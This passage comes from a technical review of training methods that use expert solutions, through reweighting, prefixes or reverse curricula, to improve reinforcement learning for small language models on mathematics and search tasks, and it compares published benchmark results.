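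Reweighting can help only so much, because it never increases a weight more than tenfold. If the student gives a token a probability of one in a million, the token's weight is only one in 100,000. A solution full of such tokens would teach the student very little, however high its advantage.

### Which changes helped

Yan and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student. They also applied the same changes to ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

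| Training | Student's rollouts only | Expert solution added |
|---|---|---|
| no other change | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| with reweighting | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| without clipping | 44.9 | – |
| with reweighting and without clipping | – | 50.1 |

Adding the expert solution by itself lowered the average by about a point. The average rose only when the student also learned more from unlikely tokens. Reweighting the student's own rollouts lowered the average, so the improvement depends on having outside text to learn from.

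The clipping in this experiment seems to be the one applied to the student's own rollouts. The paper's appendix describes removing it, although the main formula keeps it. Training takes two update steps on each batch. If the expert solution changes the student a lot in the first step, more of the student's own tokens will fall outside the clipping limits in the second. Yan and colleagues did observe more frequent clipping with LUFFY.

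The final figure of 50.1 is probably too high. Yan and colleagues chose the constant 0.1 from five values by comparing accuracy, apparently on the same benchmarks. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) reimplemented LUFFY in newer software with the original settings, corrected an error in how it averaged the loss, and got 46.3. That is less than a point above the 45.5 that Yan and colleagues reported for ordinary reinforcement learning. But the two numbers come from different software, and Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain is real.

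### Smaller and weaker students

Yan and colleagues tried LUFFY on three other students, with these average scores on the same six benchmarks:

| Student | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.0 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.4 | 35.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 9.6 | 13.2 |

The smallest student gained the most. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 61.8% with reinforcement learning alone to 80.2% with LUFFY, and its average exceeded the 35.7 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size. An eight-point difference is unlikely to come from the choice of one constant, so this is the best evidence for LUFFY.

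Llama-3.1-8B is larger but much weaker at mathematics, and LUFFY helped it less. Most of its gain came from MATH-500, where its score rose from 23.4% to 39.0%. It still solved almost no AIME problems, and its average score stayed below that of Meta's instruction-tuned version, which was 17.1.

The Llama scores also come from an easier training set. Yan and colleagues sorted problems by the length of DeepSeek-R1's correct solution, assuming that harder problems need longer solutions. The easy set had 7,300 problems with solutions of up to 2,000 tokens, and the hard set had 25,400 with solutions of up to 4,000. Reinforcement learning alone and LUFFY both raised Llama's training reward on the easy set. On the hard set, the reward rose steadily with LUFFY but fell to zero with reinforcement learning alone.

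This is close to the situation that expert solutions should help with, but scarce successes may not be the only reason for the collapse. The hard set appears to include the easy problems, which would make up more than a quarter of it, so the student should have had some successes to learn from. The training also used a small entropy bonus and no KL penalty. When every attempt in a group failed, only the bonus would still have changed the student, pushing it towards more random text. A run without the bonus would show whether Llama needed the expert solutions to avoid the collapse, or just needed some reward signal to outweigh the bonus.

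### Experiments in which expert solutions did harm

Yan and colleagues also tried a simpler combination, keeping the seven student rollouts and training on the expert solution with the ordinary SFT loss. The average fell to 40.1, more than five points below reinforcement learning alone. The student's solutions soon grew longer than the expert's, which suggests the student was copying the style of long reasoning without using it to reach answers.

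Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in *SuperRL*. When they added expert solutions to the student's rollouts in GRPO, validation accuracy declined throughout training. They give no figures, but report this decline on every benchmark they tried, including LIMO (817 hard mathematics problems) and HiTab (questions about tables).

Although they describe the expert solutions as extra rollouts, their formula multiplies each solution's log-probability by its reward and a constant. For a correct solution, with a reward of 1, this is the SFT loss times the constant. The formula has no probability ratio and uses the reward rather than the advantage, so the imitation doesn't fade as the student improves. The method is therefore nearly the same combination that failed for Yan and colleagues, and it contradicts LUFFY much less than it first appears to.

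Liu and colleagues blamed the distance between the expert's text and the student's, and tried to reduce it by having the student rewrite each expert solution in its own words. This failed too. The rewrites often changed the meaning, especially when there were many steps, but each still received the original's reward, so training reinforced mistakes. Checking each rewrite's final answer would have removed many of the bad ones. Without that check, the experiment can't show whether solutions closer to the student's own text are safer to learn from.

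Qu and colleagues tried using human-written solutions to hard problems that their student had failed 128 times in a row. Adding the solutions as extra rollouts distorted the student's way of reasoning and made training unstable. SFT on the same solutions didn't work either. After several passes, the student had memorized them, and its outputs varied too little for reinforcement learning to work. With fewer passes, it didn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

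Human solutions are usually short and leave out the false starts and checking that fill a reasoning model's text, so they may be especially unlike what such a student would write. But this experiment also used a different student and much harder problems than most of LUFFY's. A fair test of whether it matters who wrote the solutions would train the same student separately on human and model-written solutions to the same problems.

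### Four expert examples for a search agent

A very small number of expert examples can be enough to get training started. In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. One question is whether a mosque and a mansion in Istanbul are in the same neighborhood, so the model has to look up each building and compare the results. They used four RTX 3090 GPUs and 144 rollouts per step, while comparable work had used about 3,000 rollouts per step.

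With so few rollouts, the student rarely found the right documents and then answered correctly. Models trained with other methods on the same budget learned to answer from memory after at most one search. The best of them matched the reference answer exactly on 11.9% of questions, averaged over six benchmarks.

Han and colleagues added four expert examples, in which a 32-billion-parameter model searched, read the results and searched again. For the first 50 steps, every group contained one expert example and four attempts by the student at the same question. If only the expert succeeds in such a group, GRPO's standardized advantages are +2 for the expert and −0.5 for each failed attempt. After those 50 steps, training continued for 215 steps on other questions without expert examples.

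Without the four examples, the student scored zero on every benchmark. With them, it averaged 16.5% after ordinary GRPO and 22.0% with the full method, which also rewards finding relevant documents and continues promising attempts from partway through. The student made about three searches per question. Two other random sets of four examples gave 24.3% and 22.3%, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice.

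Some of the benefit may have come from learning the answer format. The untrained student scored almost zero even when a fixed retrieval step supplied documents, whereas the other low-budget methods scored around 8% to 12% without expert examples. Four examples are plenty to teach a format, but learning it doesn't explain why the student kept searching, the habit that SFT failed to teach in Verma's web-search example.

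Han and colleagues also compared ways of correcting for the difference between the student's and the expert's token probabilities. The exact correction weights each example by the product of its tokens' probability ratios (student over expert), and the student scored zero with it. If the student gives each token half the probability that the expert gave it, the weight after 100 tokens is about 10⁻³⁰, so the example has practically no effect on training. The weight shrinks further as the expert's text becomes less like the student's. The student scored 13.3% when each search query or answer was corrected separately, and 22.0% with no correction.

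### How much imitation, and for how long

Leaving out the correction means training on the expert's text at full strength, as SFT does, which is what did harm in the experiments with an added SFT loss. One difference is how long the full-strength training lasted. The table shows how strongly each method trains on an expert token that the student gives a probability of 0.01, in a group where all the student's attempts fail. SFT has a weight of 1.

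| Method | Weight | When imitation stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY without reweighting | 0.009 | gradually, as the student succeeds | 1 point worse than reinforcement learning alone |
| LUFFY with reweighting | 0.07 | gradually, as the student succeeds | 2 to 5 points better |
| Added SFT loss, Yan and colleagues | 1 | never | 5 points worse |
| Added expert solutions, Liu and colleagues | a constant | never | accuracy fell throughout |
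| Expert examples, Han and colleagues | about 2 | after 50 steps | from zero to at least 16.5% |

Strong imitation did harm when it continued throughout reinforcement learning and helped when it stopped early. The tasks and students differ too much for this to be a firm rule, but it makes sense that a student that has learned to solve some problems in its own way gains little from imitating the expert's wording on every batch.

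SuperRL, the method that Liu and colleagues finally adopted, fits the same pattern. It trains on the expert solution with SFT when all of the student's attempts at a problem fail, and otherwise uses reinforcement learning without the expert solution. Liu and colleagues trained separately on each of five mathematics datasets and tested each resulting model on seven. SuperRL beat reinforcement learning alone in 24 of the 35 combinations and did worse in 10.

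On HiTab, however, SuperRL scored 18.5%, compared with 30.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 38.6% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method stopped using the expert solutions too soon, since a single lucky success switches a problem to reinforcement learning. A model learning an unfamiliar kind of task may need to imitate expert solutions for longer first.

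How much a student gains from LUFFY depends on how far its own text is from the expert's. Yan and colleagues compared their trained models' text with DeepSeek-R1's using BLEU, which scores shared sequences of words from 0 to 100. The score was 8.8 after reinforcement learning alone, 44.8 after LUFFY and 57.5 after SFT, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to write much more like DeepSeek-R1 even with the low weights. A student that finds the expert's tokens less likely to begin with would have lower weights and learn more slowly. This could be why LUFFY did less for Llama, and it would mean that the method gives the least help to the students that most need it.

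### Copying first and reinforcement learning afterwards

Yan and colleagues compared LUFFY with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and LUFFY scored higher, 50.1 to 48.2. Researchers reported similar advantages for several later methods that combine SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage. Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs had made SFT look worse than it was in many of these comparisons.

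The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the software processes it in pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. If the developer had moved the optimizer to the CPU to save GPU memory, DeepSpeed used only the gradient from the first piece. Another bug, in the training program OpenRLHF, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the pieces, which gave too much weight to tokens in pieces with little text. Fixing both bugs raised SFT's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0, and nearly all of the improvement came from the DeepSpeed fix. LUFFY and the other combined methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline scores they were compared with.

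Limozin and colleagues then trained both students on the same DeepSeek-R1 solutions that LUFFY uses. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, new run | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, new run | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| SRFT, published score | 53.2 | 16.2 |
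| HPT, published score | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT, published score | 51.8 | 17.0 |

The combined methods differ in how they mix SFT with reinforcement learning. ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and periods of SFT on problems the student can't solve. SRFT applies both losses to every batch and adjusts their balance based on the student's entropy. HPT, like SuperRL, uses SFT when every attempt fails. Prefix-RFT has the student continue from the opening of an expert solution. CHORD combines the two losses with changing weights and scales each token by the student's uncertainty. Limozin and colleagues did not include CHORD in their comparison.

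SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat all five methods on both students. LUFFY's new run was disappointing, but even its published score of 50.1 is lower than the score of corrected SFT alone. SRFT comes closest on Qwen, but its original comparison also used a weak SFT baseline, trained at a tenth of the usual learning rate. With the usual SFT settings, SRFT's lead over SFT alone shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1, on a slightly different set of tests.

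The advantage of copying first is clearest with Llama. After SFT, it began reinforcement learning with about 60% of its training attempts correct, so it could learn from most groups. With LUFFY, it began near zero and its reward hardly rose in 500 steps. The LUFFY run used the full training set, which is harder than the sets Yan and colleagues had used for Llama. The expert solution provided a signal in every all-fail group, but that signal was too weak for a general-purpose model to learn mathematical reasoning in 500 steps.

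SFT involves far more imitation than LUFFY. In the original experiments, LUFFY went through the expert solutions about 1.4 times, while SFT went through them three times, at full weight and with a learning rate 50 times as high. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already learned a lot of mathematics and could make use of a little guidance, but Llama probably needed far more direct instruction than LUFFY gives. Han and colleagues also found that more imitation helped their search agent. SFT on 5,276 expert examples before reinforcement learning raised its average to 30.8%, compared with 22.0% for the four examples.

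A shortened version of copying first scored 55.6 on Qwen and used a little over half as much computation as LUFFY. It ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of the usual 500, at a higher learning rate.

On three tests outside mathematics, Qwen did slightly better with SFT followed by reinforcement learning than with the new run of LUFFY, averaging 59.9 against 58.0. With SFT alone it averaged 52.4. On the science questions of GPQA, it scored 24.6% after SFT alone, about what guessing would give, and 40.6% after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. Mathematics problems can't have taught it much science, so SFT had probably made usable answers rarer without erasing what the model knew, as SFT on s1K seems to have done.

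These results don't conflict with the damage from SFT on s1K, because the training set here was more varied and about 46 times as large. Limozin and colleagues warn that the same bugs may have affected other research that used these tools. Some reports of harm from SFT may therefore need checking, such as Yan and colleagues' finding that it lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 34.4 to 29.0.

Limozin and colleagues did not train any student smaller than 7 billion parameters, so the largest reported gain from LUFFY, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, has not been compared with corrected SFT. They also did not try adding expert solutions to the groups of attempts from a student already trained with corrected SFT. That might help on problems the student still fails every time, where reinforcement learning alone has no successful attempts to learn from.

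## Starting attempts partway through an expert solution

Adding a complete expert solution to the group gives the student something to learn from when all its own attempts fail, but the student then learns by imitation, and much of the text may be too unlike its own. The student can also be given only the opening part of the solution, called the prefix, and write the rest itself. The checker marks the result, and training makes successful endings more likely.

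The main test of this idea on small students used BREAD (Branched Rollouts and Expert Anchors for Densified rewards), which Zhang and colleagues developed after SFT on s1K made their students worse. On a difficult set of mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter student did much better with BREAD than with GRPO alone or with SFT followed by GRPO, but a 1.5-billion-parameter student did barely better than with GRPO alone.

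### Learning a task from its end

In the earlier example, a problem has ten steps and the student gets each one right half the time. The table shows what happens when an expert has already written some of the steps. The last column gives the share of groups of eight that would be informative.

| Steps left for the student | Success rate | Informative groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.8% |
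| 5 | 1 in 32 | 22% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 66% |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 99% |

Once the student can do the last step reliably, it can start one step earlier, where it again faces only one unreliable step. The work needed to learn the whole solution this way grows linearly with the number of steps. Without the prefix, each additional step doubles the number of attempts needed for a first success.

This approach, called a reverse curriculum, predates reasoning models. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used it for robot tasks such as fitting a ring over a peg, starting near the goal and moving the start further away as the robot improved. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) applied it to a difficult Atari game, starting near the end of one recorded playthrough and working backwards. The demonstration was of no use without this gradual shift. The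 starting point also had to be adjusted to the agent's progress, because a schedule fixed in advance did not give good results on this game.

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called R3. They trained Llama2-7B on eight reasoning tasks, first with SFT and then with PPO from five or six starting points in each expert solution. Moving the start back in stages gave an average score of 62.8%, slightly above the 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy fell sharply whenever the stage changed. Mixing all the starting points throughout training gave 65.6%. Xi and colleagues suspect that the staged version overfitted to patterns that worked only for short endings.

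### How BREAD finds a starting point

In BREAD, the student first makes eight attempts at the problem without any of the expert solution. If any of them is correct, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If all eight fail, BREAD looks for a prefix of the expert solution from which the student succeeds some of the time.

For this search, the program divides the expert solution into ten parts, each with about the same number of sentences or paragraphs. It adds the first five parts to the prompt, and the student writes eight continuations. If they all fail, the program next tries a point halfway between five parts and ten, and if they all succeed, it tries one halfway between zero and five. The search keeps halving the range until a group of eight contains both correct and wrong continuations, and GRPO then updates the student on that group.

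In the ten-step example, a five-step prefix leaves a success rate of 1 in 32, so all eight continuations will probably fail. The next prefix has seven steps (7.5, rounded down). With three steps left, the success rate is 1 in 8, and the group has about a two-in-three chance of being informative.

The update compares continuations of the same expert prefix and trains the student only on the tokens it generated, using the prefix as context. BREAD therefore avoids LUFFY's difficulty with expert tokens to which the student assigns very low probability, and it doesn't need the teacher's probabilities.

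Each prefix the program tries requires another eight rollouts, so a hard problem may take about 40 rollouts instead of eight. The search can also fail because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a student may be unable to follow the expert's argument even when it can read the whole solution. If the prefix ends just before the answer, the student may only have to copy a number into a box, and it would learn little from succeeding.

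### What the random-walk model proves

Zhang and colleagues' simple model of why SFT can fail also shows how much a prefix could help. In that model, the student starts at 0 on a line and tries to reach K by moving at random, while the expert gets there in T jumps that the student can't copy. Each attempt can last at most L moves. The proof about BREAD also assumes that the expert's jumps are similar in size, between K/(cT) and cK/T for some constant c.

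Suppose that K = 1,000, T = 500, L = 10,000 and c = 1, so every jump covers two positions. SFT has no effect on this student, and in reinforcement learning the chance that a single attempt reaches the goal is at most

2e^(−K²/2L) = 2e^(−50)

Even if the student made e^25 attempts, or about 70 billion, the chance of a single success would be at most 2e^(−25), about 3 in 100 billion, so it would almost certainly learn nothing. The paper's lemma has a misprint. It gives the probability of learning nothing as at least 2e^(−K²/4L), which is too close to zero to be a useful bound. The correct bound is 1 − 2e^(−K²/4L), which matches the proof and a later remark in the paper.

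BREAD starts the student at the expert's last position before the goal, 998. From there it has to cover two positions, and a random walk manages this within 20 moves about two times in three. The program stores the successful path. In the next round the student starts at 996 and only has to reach the stored path, and so on back to 0. The theorem requires L to be at least 5c²K²/T, which is exactly 10,000 here. With 12 attempts in each of the 500 rounds, the chance that any round fails is at most

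T · e^(−12) = 500 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.3%

So 6,000 attempts almost certainly succeed where 70 billion would almost certainly fail.

The proof covers a simplified version of BREAD that memorizes one path and replays it. That path can take 10,000 moves to cover 1,000 positions, and it doesn't help with any other problem. The simplified version counts an attempt as successful once it joins the stored path, whereas a language model has to finish the solution again each time. The proof also assumes that the student can continue equally well from any point the expert reached. A simulation in the paper trains the student's probabilities of moving in each direction instead of storing a path. BREAD also did better than SFT and GRPO there, but still on a single task.

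Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, prove a more general result about problems with B choices at each of H steps. For any method that learns from rewards alone, there is a problem on which it must try at least B^H/4 complete solutions to reach a 50% success rate. With hints from a correct solution, the number of attempts their method needs grows only as B · H⁵ · log B. The advantage appears only in long solutions. With two choices per step and constant factors left out, the figure with hints is larger than the rewards-only minimum at 20 steps, but about 2,000 times smaller at 40. The rewards-only result also describes the worst case, and a trained language model doesn't choose its steps blindly.

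*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle to show that a real language model can learn a general skill this way. The student reads 16 binary digits. For each one, it writes a digit of its choice, then a check digit that depends on the digit it read, the digit it chose and the previous check digit. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so a student that guesses has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding.

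The student, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, first learned the format through SFT on 1,024 examples. Reinforcement learning from the start of the problem then left its reward at 0.1, the reward for a wrong answer in the correct format. AdaBack, a method that shortens the prefix as the student improves, solved the puzzle, including on new inputs, in fewer than 700 training steps. R3, which uses a fixed mixture of starting points, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 steps. Amani and colleagues designed the puzzle to make both SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning fail, so it shows that such tasks exist but doesn't show that they are common.

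### How much BREAD helped

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct students on MATH and on the harder NuminaMath-CoT. The table gives percentage scores. "Same problems" means SFT on the expert solutions to only the problems for which BREAD needed a prefix.

| Training | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, MATH | 1.5B, NuminaMath | 3B, NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.0 | 68.1 | 34.7 | 47.5 |
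| SFT on all solutions, then GRPO | 77.4 | 84.6 | 24.2 | 53.7 |
| SFT on the same problems, then GRPO | 70.6 | 79.4 | 23.4 | 50.2 |
| SFT on as many random problems, then GRPO | 71.2 | 73.5 | 35.6 | 51.9 |
| BREAD | 78.8 | 84.3 | 36.1 | 64.7 |

On MATH, BREAD did far better than GRPO and about as well as SFT on all the expert solutions followed by GRPO. Its clearest success was on NuminaMath-CoT, where the 3-billion-parameter student scored 11 points higher than with the best alternative. The student scored only 50.2% after SFT on the same problems, so BREAD's advantage there came from how it used the expert solutions rather than which ones it used.

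The smaller student gained only 1.4 points over GRPO on NuminaMath-CoT, and half a point over SFT on random problems followed by GRPO. It may have been too weak to continue the expert's solutions. Alternatively, about 36% may be close to the highest score a model this small can reach within the test's 8,192-token limit, since DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored only 36.8% despite training on far more data. Figures on how often the prefix search succeeded for each student would help decide between these explanations.

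Over 300 steps with the larger student, BREAD needed a prefix for 36.7% of the problems on NuminaMath-CoT and 19.1% on MATH. A developer could therefore wait until the student has failed a problem before buying or generating an expert solution for it. On NuminaMath-CoT, BREAD matched the final accuracy of SFT followed by GRPO in a quarter of the training steps. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it used about 75% less computation, even counting the extra rollouts for the search.

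Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing one of the eight rollouts with the complete expert solution on every problem. This is similar to LUFFY, but it compares the student's probability for each expert token with the student's own earlier probability, not the teacher's, so the student trains on unlikely tokens at full weight. This version did better than GRPO but worse than BREAD. They suspect that the expert's text was too different from the student's, and that the student learns more when it has to work out the remaining steps itself.

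For a harder test, they took 500 problems that the larger student had failed three times in a row after SFT. They trained on 400 of these and tested on the other 100. GRPO, SFT and the two combined brought little or no improvement, while accuracy with BREAD kept rising. The share of problems on which all eight unaided attempts failed fell steadily with BREAD but stayed high with GRPO.

The paper describes these problems as unsolvable for the student, but three failures aren't enough to establish that. A student that solves a problem one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time. The test still shows that BREAD can learn from problems on which the other methods make little progress.

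### Keeping the prefix at the right length

BREAD accepts any prefix that gives at least one success and one failure. A group with one success in eight is informative but gives a fairly weak signal. The positive advantages in a group sum to an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This amount is largest at 50% and less than half as large at one in eight. Later methods therefore try to keep the success rate near 50%.

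AdaBack does this separately for each problem. It reveals a random fraction of the solution. If the average reward reaches a threshold, it reveals less the next time the problem comes up, and otherwise it reveals more. On pairs of GSM8K problems joined into one, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 0% with reinforcement learning alone, 42.7% with SFT first and 49.2% with AdaBack. On MATH the scores were much closer, at 15.0%, 17.7% and 19.1%.

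AdaBack did better than R3's fixed mixture on the hardest of three mathematics sets (9.0% against 6.6% for a 1-billion-parameter student) and slightly worse on the easiest, GSM8K. It brought no gain when the student could already solve nearly all the training problems, as Qwen2.5-1.5B could on GSM8K. Amani and colleagues also note that each problem comes up only a few times in a large training set, so AdaBack has little chance to adjust that problem's prefix.

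Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, avoids this by pooling results across many problems. His method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, sets one basic prefix length for the whole training set, as a fraction of each solution. Every ten updates, it compares the recent success rate with a target of 50%. It draws a straight line through the last two measurements of prefix length and success rate, and moves the basic length towards the point where the line crosses 50%. Problems that the student found harder in a trial before training get somewhat longer prefixes, and easier ones get shorter prefixes. In the last fifth of training, the prefixes shrink to zero.

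The training set had about 6,800 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 new problems of the same difficulty, attempted without any prefix. The two methods used the same amount of computation for each student.

| Student | GRPO | AdaPrefix-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 46.8 | 57.6 |
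| Gemma 4 E4B | 51.7 | 59.9 |

The smallest of the three Qwen3 students gained the most, whereas BREAD had helped its smaller student the least on hard problems. This may be because the newer Qwen3 models are better at continuing long solutions. AdaPrefix-GRPO also keeps providing the prefix until the student succeeds half the time, while BREAD removes it after one success in eight attempts.

Adjusting the prefix length during training seems to matter more than the exact target success rate. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student, targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave accuracies of 46.5% to 48.2%, which are too close to tell apart. A target of 12.5% gave 41.9%. Fixing each problem's prefix length before training gave about 36%. As the student improves, fixed prefixes reveal too much of the solution, and more groups are entirely correct.

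Beliaev's compute budget doesn't include the trials that set the first prefix lengths. These took about 37,000 rollouts, compared with about 57,000 in the whole GRPO run for the 1.7-billion-parameter student. They involved no updates, so counting them would add at most about a sixth to the computation. That doesn't explain an 18-point gain, especially since GRPO remained far behind even with about twice the computation.

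### Whether to train on the prefix as well

BREAD and AdaPrefix-GRPO never train the student to write the expert's text. This protects the student from harmful imitation, but it may also limit what the student can learn, because a reward of 0 or 1 for a whole rollout carries very little information, while an expert solution contains a correct choice for every token.

*UFT* provides evidence that small students need some of that information. The method gradually shortens the hint until it is gone after the first 300 steps. Using the hints only as starting points worked better than R3 but not as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and with Llama-3.2-1B it worked worse than SFT alone. Liu and colleagues then added a term that also trains the student to write the hint, and small students did as well as with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Beliaev's students improved greatly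 without such a term, perhaps because they already had most of the knowledge they needed. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern in *MOER*, which is that although the student writes the continuation, it is on-policy only for the problem with the prefix attached. The prefix leads the student into situations it would rarely reach from the problem alone. Consistent with this, they found that the student gave lower probabilities to the tokens in its continuations than to those in its ordinary attempts.

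Training only on continuations that end correctly adds another bias, because it makes the student's way of finishing look more reliable than it is. BREAD avoids this bias by training on wrong continuations as well as correct ones, though it is still susceptible to the first problem.

MOER adds an attempt that starts from an expert prefix to a group of ordinary attempts, as LUFFY does with a complete expert solution. The prefix shrinks from the full reasoning to a tenth of it during training. If the student's continuation is wrong, MOER replaces the whole attempt with the complete expert solution. It treats both the prefix and the continuation as off-policy text and trains on them with a softened form of SFT, which reduces the weight of any token whose probability under the student is below 0.1.

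With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the full method averaged 49.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. Dropping the correction for bias and treating the continuation as ordinary on-policy text lowered the average only to 48.9%, but the student's solutions became much too long late in training. Without replacing failed continuations, the method scored at most 46.2%, and training eventually collapsed.

LUFFY scored 48.4% in the same comparison, and the two methods tied at 38.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Zhong and colleagues also list SFT followed by reinforcement learning at 48.2%, the same figure as in the original LUFFY paper. Limozin and colleagues corrected that baseline to 57.0%, so MOER's 49.1% is slightly above LUFFY's score but well below the corrected baseline. Their comparison did not include BREAD, and AdaPrefix-GRPO has been compared only with a light version of the baseline that used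 a single pass of SFT over the solutions.

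## Partial solutions as prompts, and whether the skill survives without them

Practice at completing a solution from a given prefix may not teach a student to start one itself. BREAD and AdaPrefix-GRPO address this by removing the prefix as the student improves. POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration, January 2026) keeps each problem's prefix fixed throughout training, but has the student attempt every hard problem both with and without it.

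Qu and colleagues tested POPE on the problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, and the model learned to solve more of them unaided. Its first-attempt accuracy rose slightly when it trained on hard problems alone, but substantially when most of the training problems were easy. In a later test by another group, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters gained almost nothing on new problems.

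### A fixed prefix in the prompt

POPE chooses each prefix once, before training. A program cuts the expert solution at evenly spaced points, gives the student each resulting prefix, and keeps the shortest one from which the student reaches the correct answer at least once. If the student fails from all of them, the program picks a random prefix that covers less than a quarter of the solution. BREAD searches for prefixes during training, so its choice can change as the student improves.

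The prefix goes into the prompt with an instruction to study the partial solution, identify the steps it already contains, and continue from where it stops. The training set also contains the problem by itself, so guided and unguided versions appear in equal numbers. GRPO treats the two versions as separate problems and compares each attempt only with others from the same prompt. The student never trains on the prefix.

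One of the hard problems is to find the smallest upper limit on a sum of n fractions made from positive numbers arranged in a circle. The prefix names the sum, explains that any particular choice of numbers gives a lower bound on the answer, and ends after proposing the sequence 1, x, x² and so on, with x very small. The student has to work out what the sum approaches and judge whether another choice could give a larger sum.

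### Why the skill might carry over

Suppose a student has a 2% chance of reaching a useful intermediate result unaided, and a 1% chance of finishing correctly from there. It solves the problem about once in 5,000 attempts, so almost every group of eight fails completely. A prefix that supplies the intermediate result lets the student practice only the second half. If practice raises the chance of finishing from there to 50%, unaided attempts succeed 1% of the time, and about one group in 13 is informative because it contains a success. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then reward the unaided attempts that reach the intermediate result.

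Qu and colleagues call this stitching. It works only if the model's unaided attempts reach a point similar to where its guided attempts begin, which is doubtful if the model would never write the expert's prefix itself. They argue that backtracking provides the overlap. After reading the prefix, a reasoning model often restates the problem, rechecks the expert's steps or starts again by another route. Its guided attempts therefore pass through situations it could also reach alone, and what it learns there carries over to unaided attempts.

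On this account, the prefix needn't shrink during training, because the student works back towards the start of the problem by itself. But in Beliaev's experiments, fixed prefixes worked much worse than adjusted ones. He used a different method and student, so it's unclear whether adjusting the prefixes would also help POPE.

### Forbidding the student to restate the prefix

To test the explanation, Qu and colleagues changed the instruction to tell the student to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it, and to begin with the next step. If the transfer from guided to unguided attempts depends on restating and rechecking, this change should weaken it.

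Under the new instruction, the student solved more problems with the prefix than it had under the original one, but its pass@32 without the prefix was lower. This is good evidence that the way a student uses a prefix affects what it learns from it. The evidence that backtracking in particular matters is weaker, because the new instruction also made the guided problems easier. Guided problems may have dominated training at the expense of the unguided ones, much as easy problems did in the earlier experiments.

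The sum-of-fractions example gives slight support to the overlap account. After training with the original instruction, the student, working unaided, looked for patterns that would push the sum towards its maximum, as the expert had. After training with the modified instruction, the student tried making all the numbers equal and considered standard inequalities. Neither solution used the sequence 1, x, x², which was the main idea in the prefix.

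Guided and unguided accuracy also converge during training with MOER, the method that adds prefixed attempts to ordinary groups. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the student absorbs the ability the prefix first provided. But MOER shortens the prefix over time, which would make the two kinds of attempt more alike even if the student had absorbed nothing. POPE's test is more informative because its prefix stays the same.

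### How much guidance added

The table gives pass@1 / pass@16 in percent. The student had no guidance in any of these tests and could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. The last two rows are baselines that use the expert solutions as SFT targets.

| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.57 / 7.42 | 48.13 / 77.29 | 29.06 / 52.99 |
| hard problems | 13.55 / 32.89 | 49.58 / 81.43 | 31.04 / 63.79 |
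| hard problems, POPE | 15.50 / 42.53 | 53.12 / 82.61 | 37.81 / 67.49 |
| hard and 256 easy | 8.22 / 23.81 | 57.19 / 82.50 | 37.19 / 62.81 |
| hard and 256 easy, POPE | 14.32 / 38.93 | 58.75 / 83.87 | 38.12 / 67.15 |
| hard and 1,000 easy | 2.24 / 25.12 | 61.88 / 83.79 | 37.03 / 60.07 |
| hard and 1,000 easy, POPE | 13.98 / 36.42 | 62.01 / 84.31 | 40.45 / 70.38 |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.00 / 12.37 | 33.89 / 64.12 | 24.50 / 48.09 |
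| SFT on prefixes with the student's own endings | 5.14 / 24.50 | 38.12 / 77.62 | 30.08 / 50.91 |

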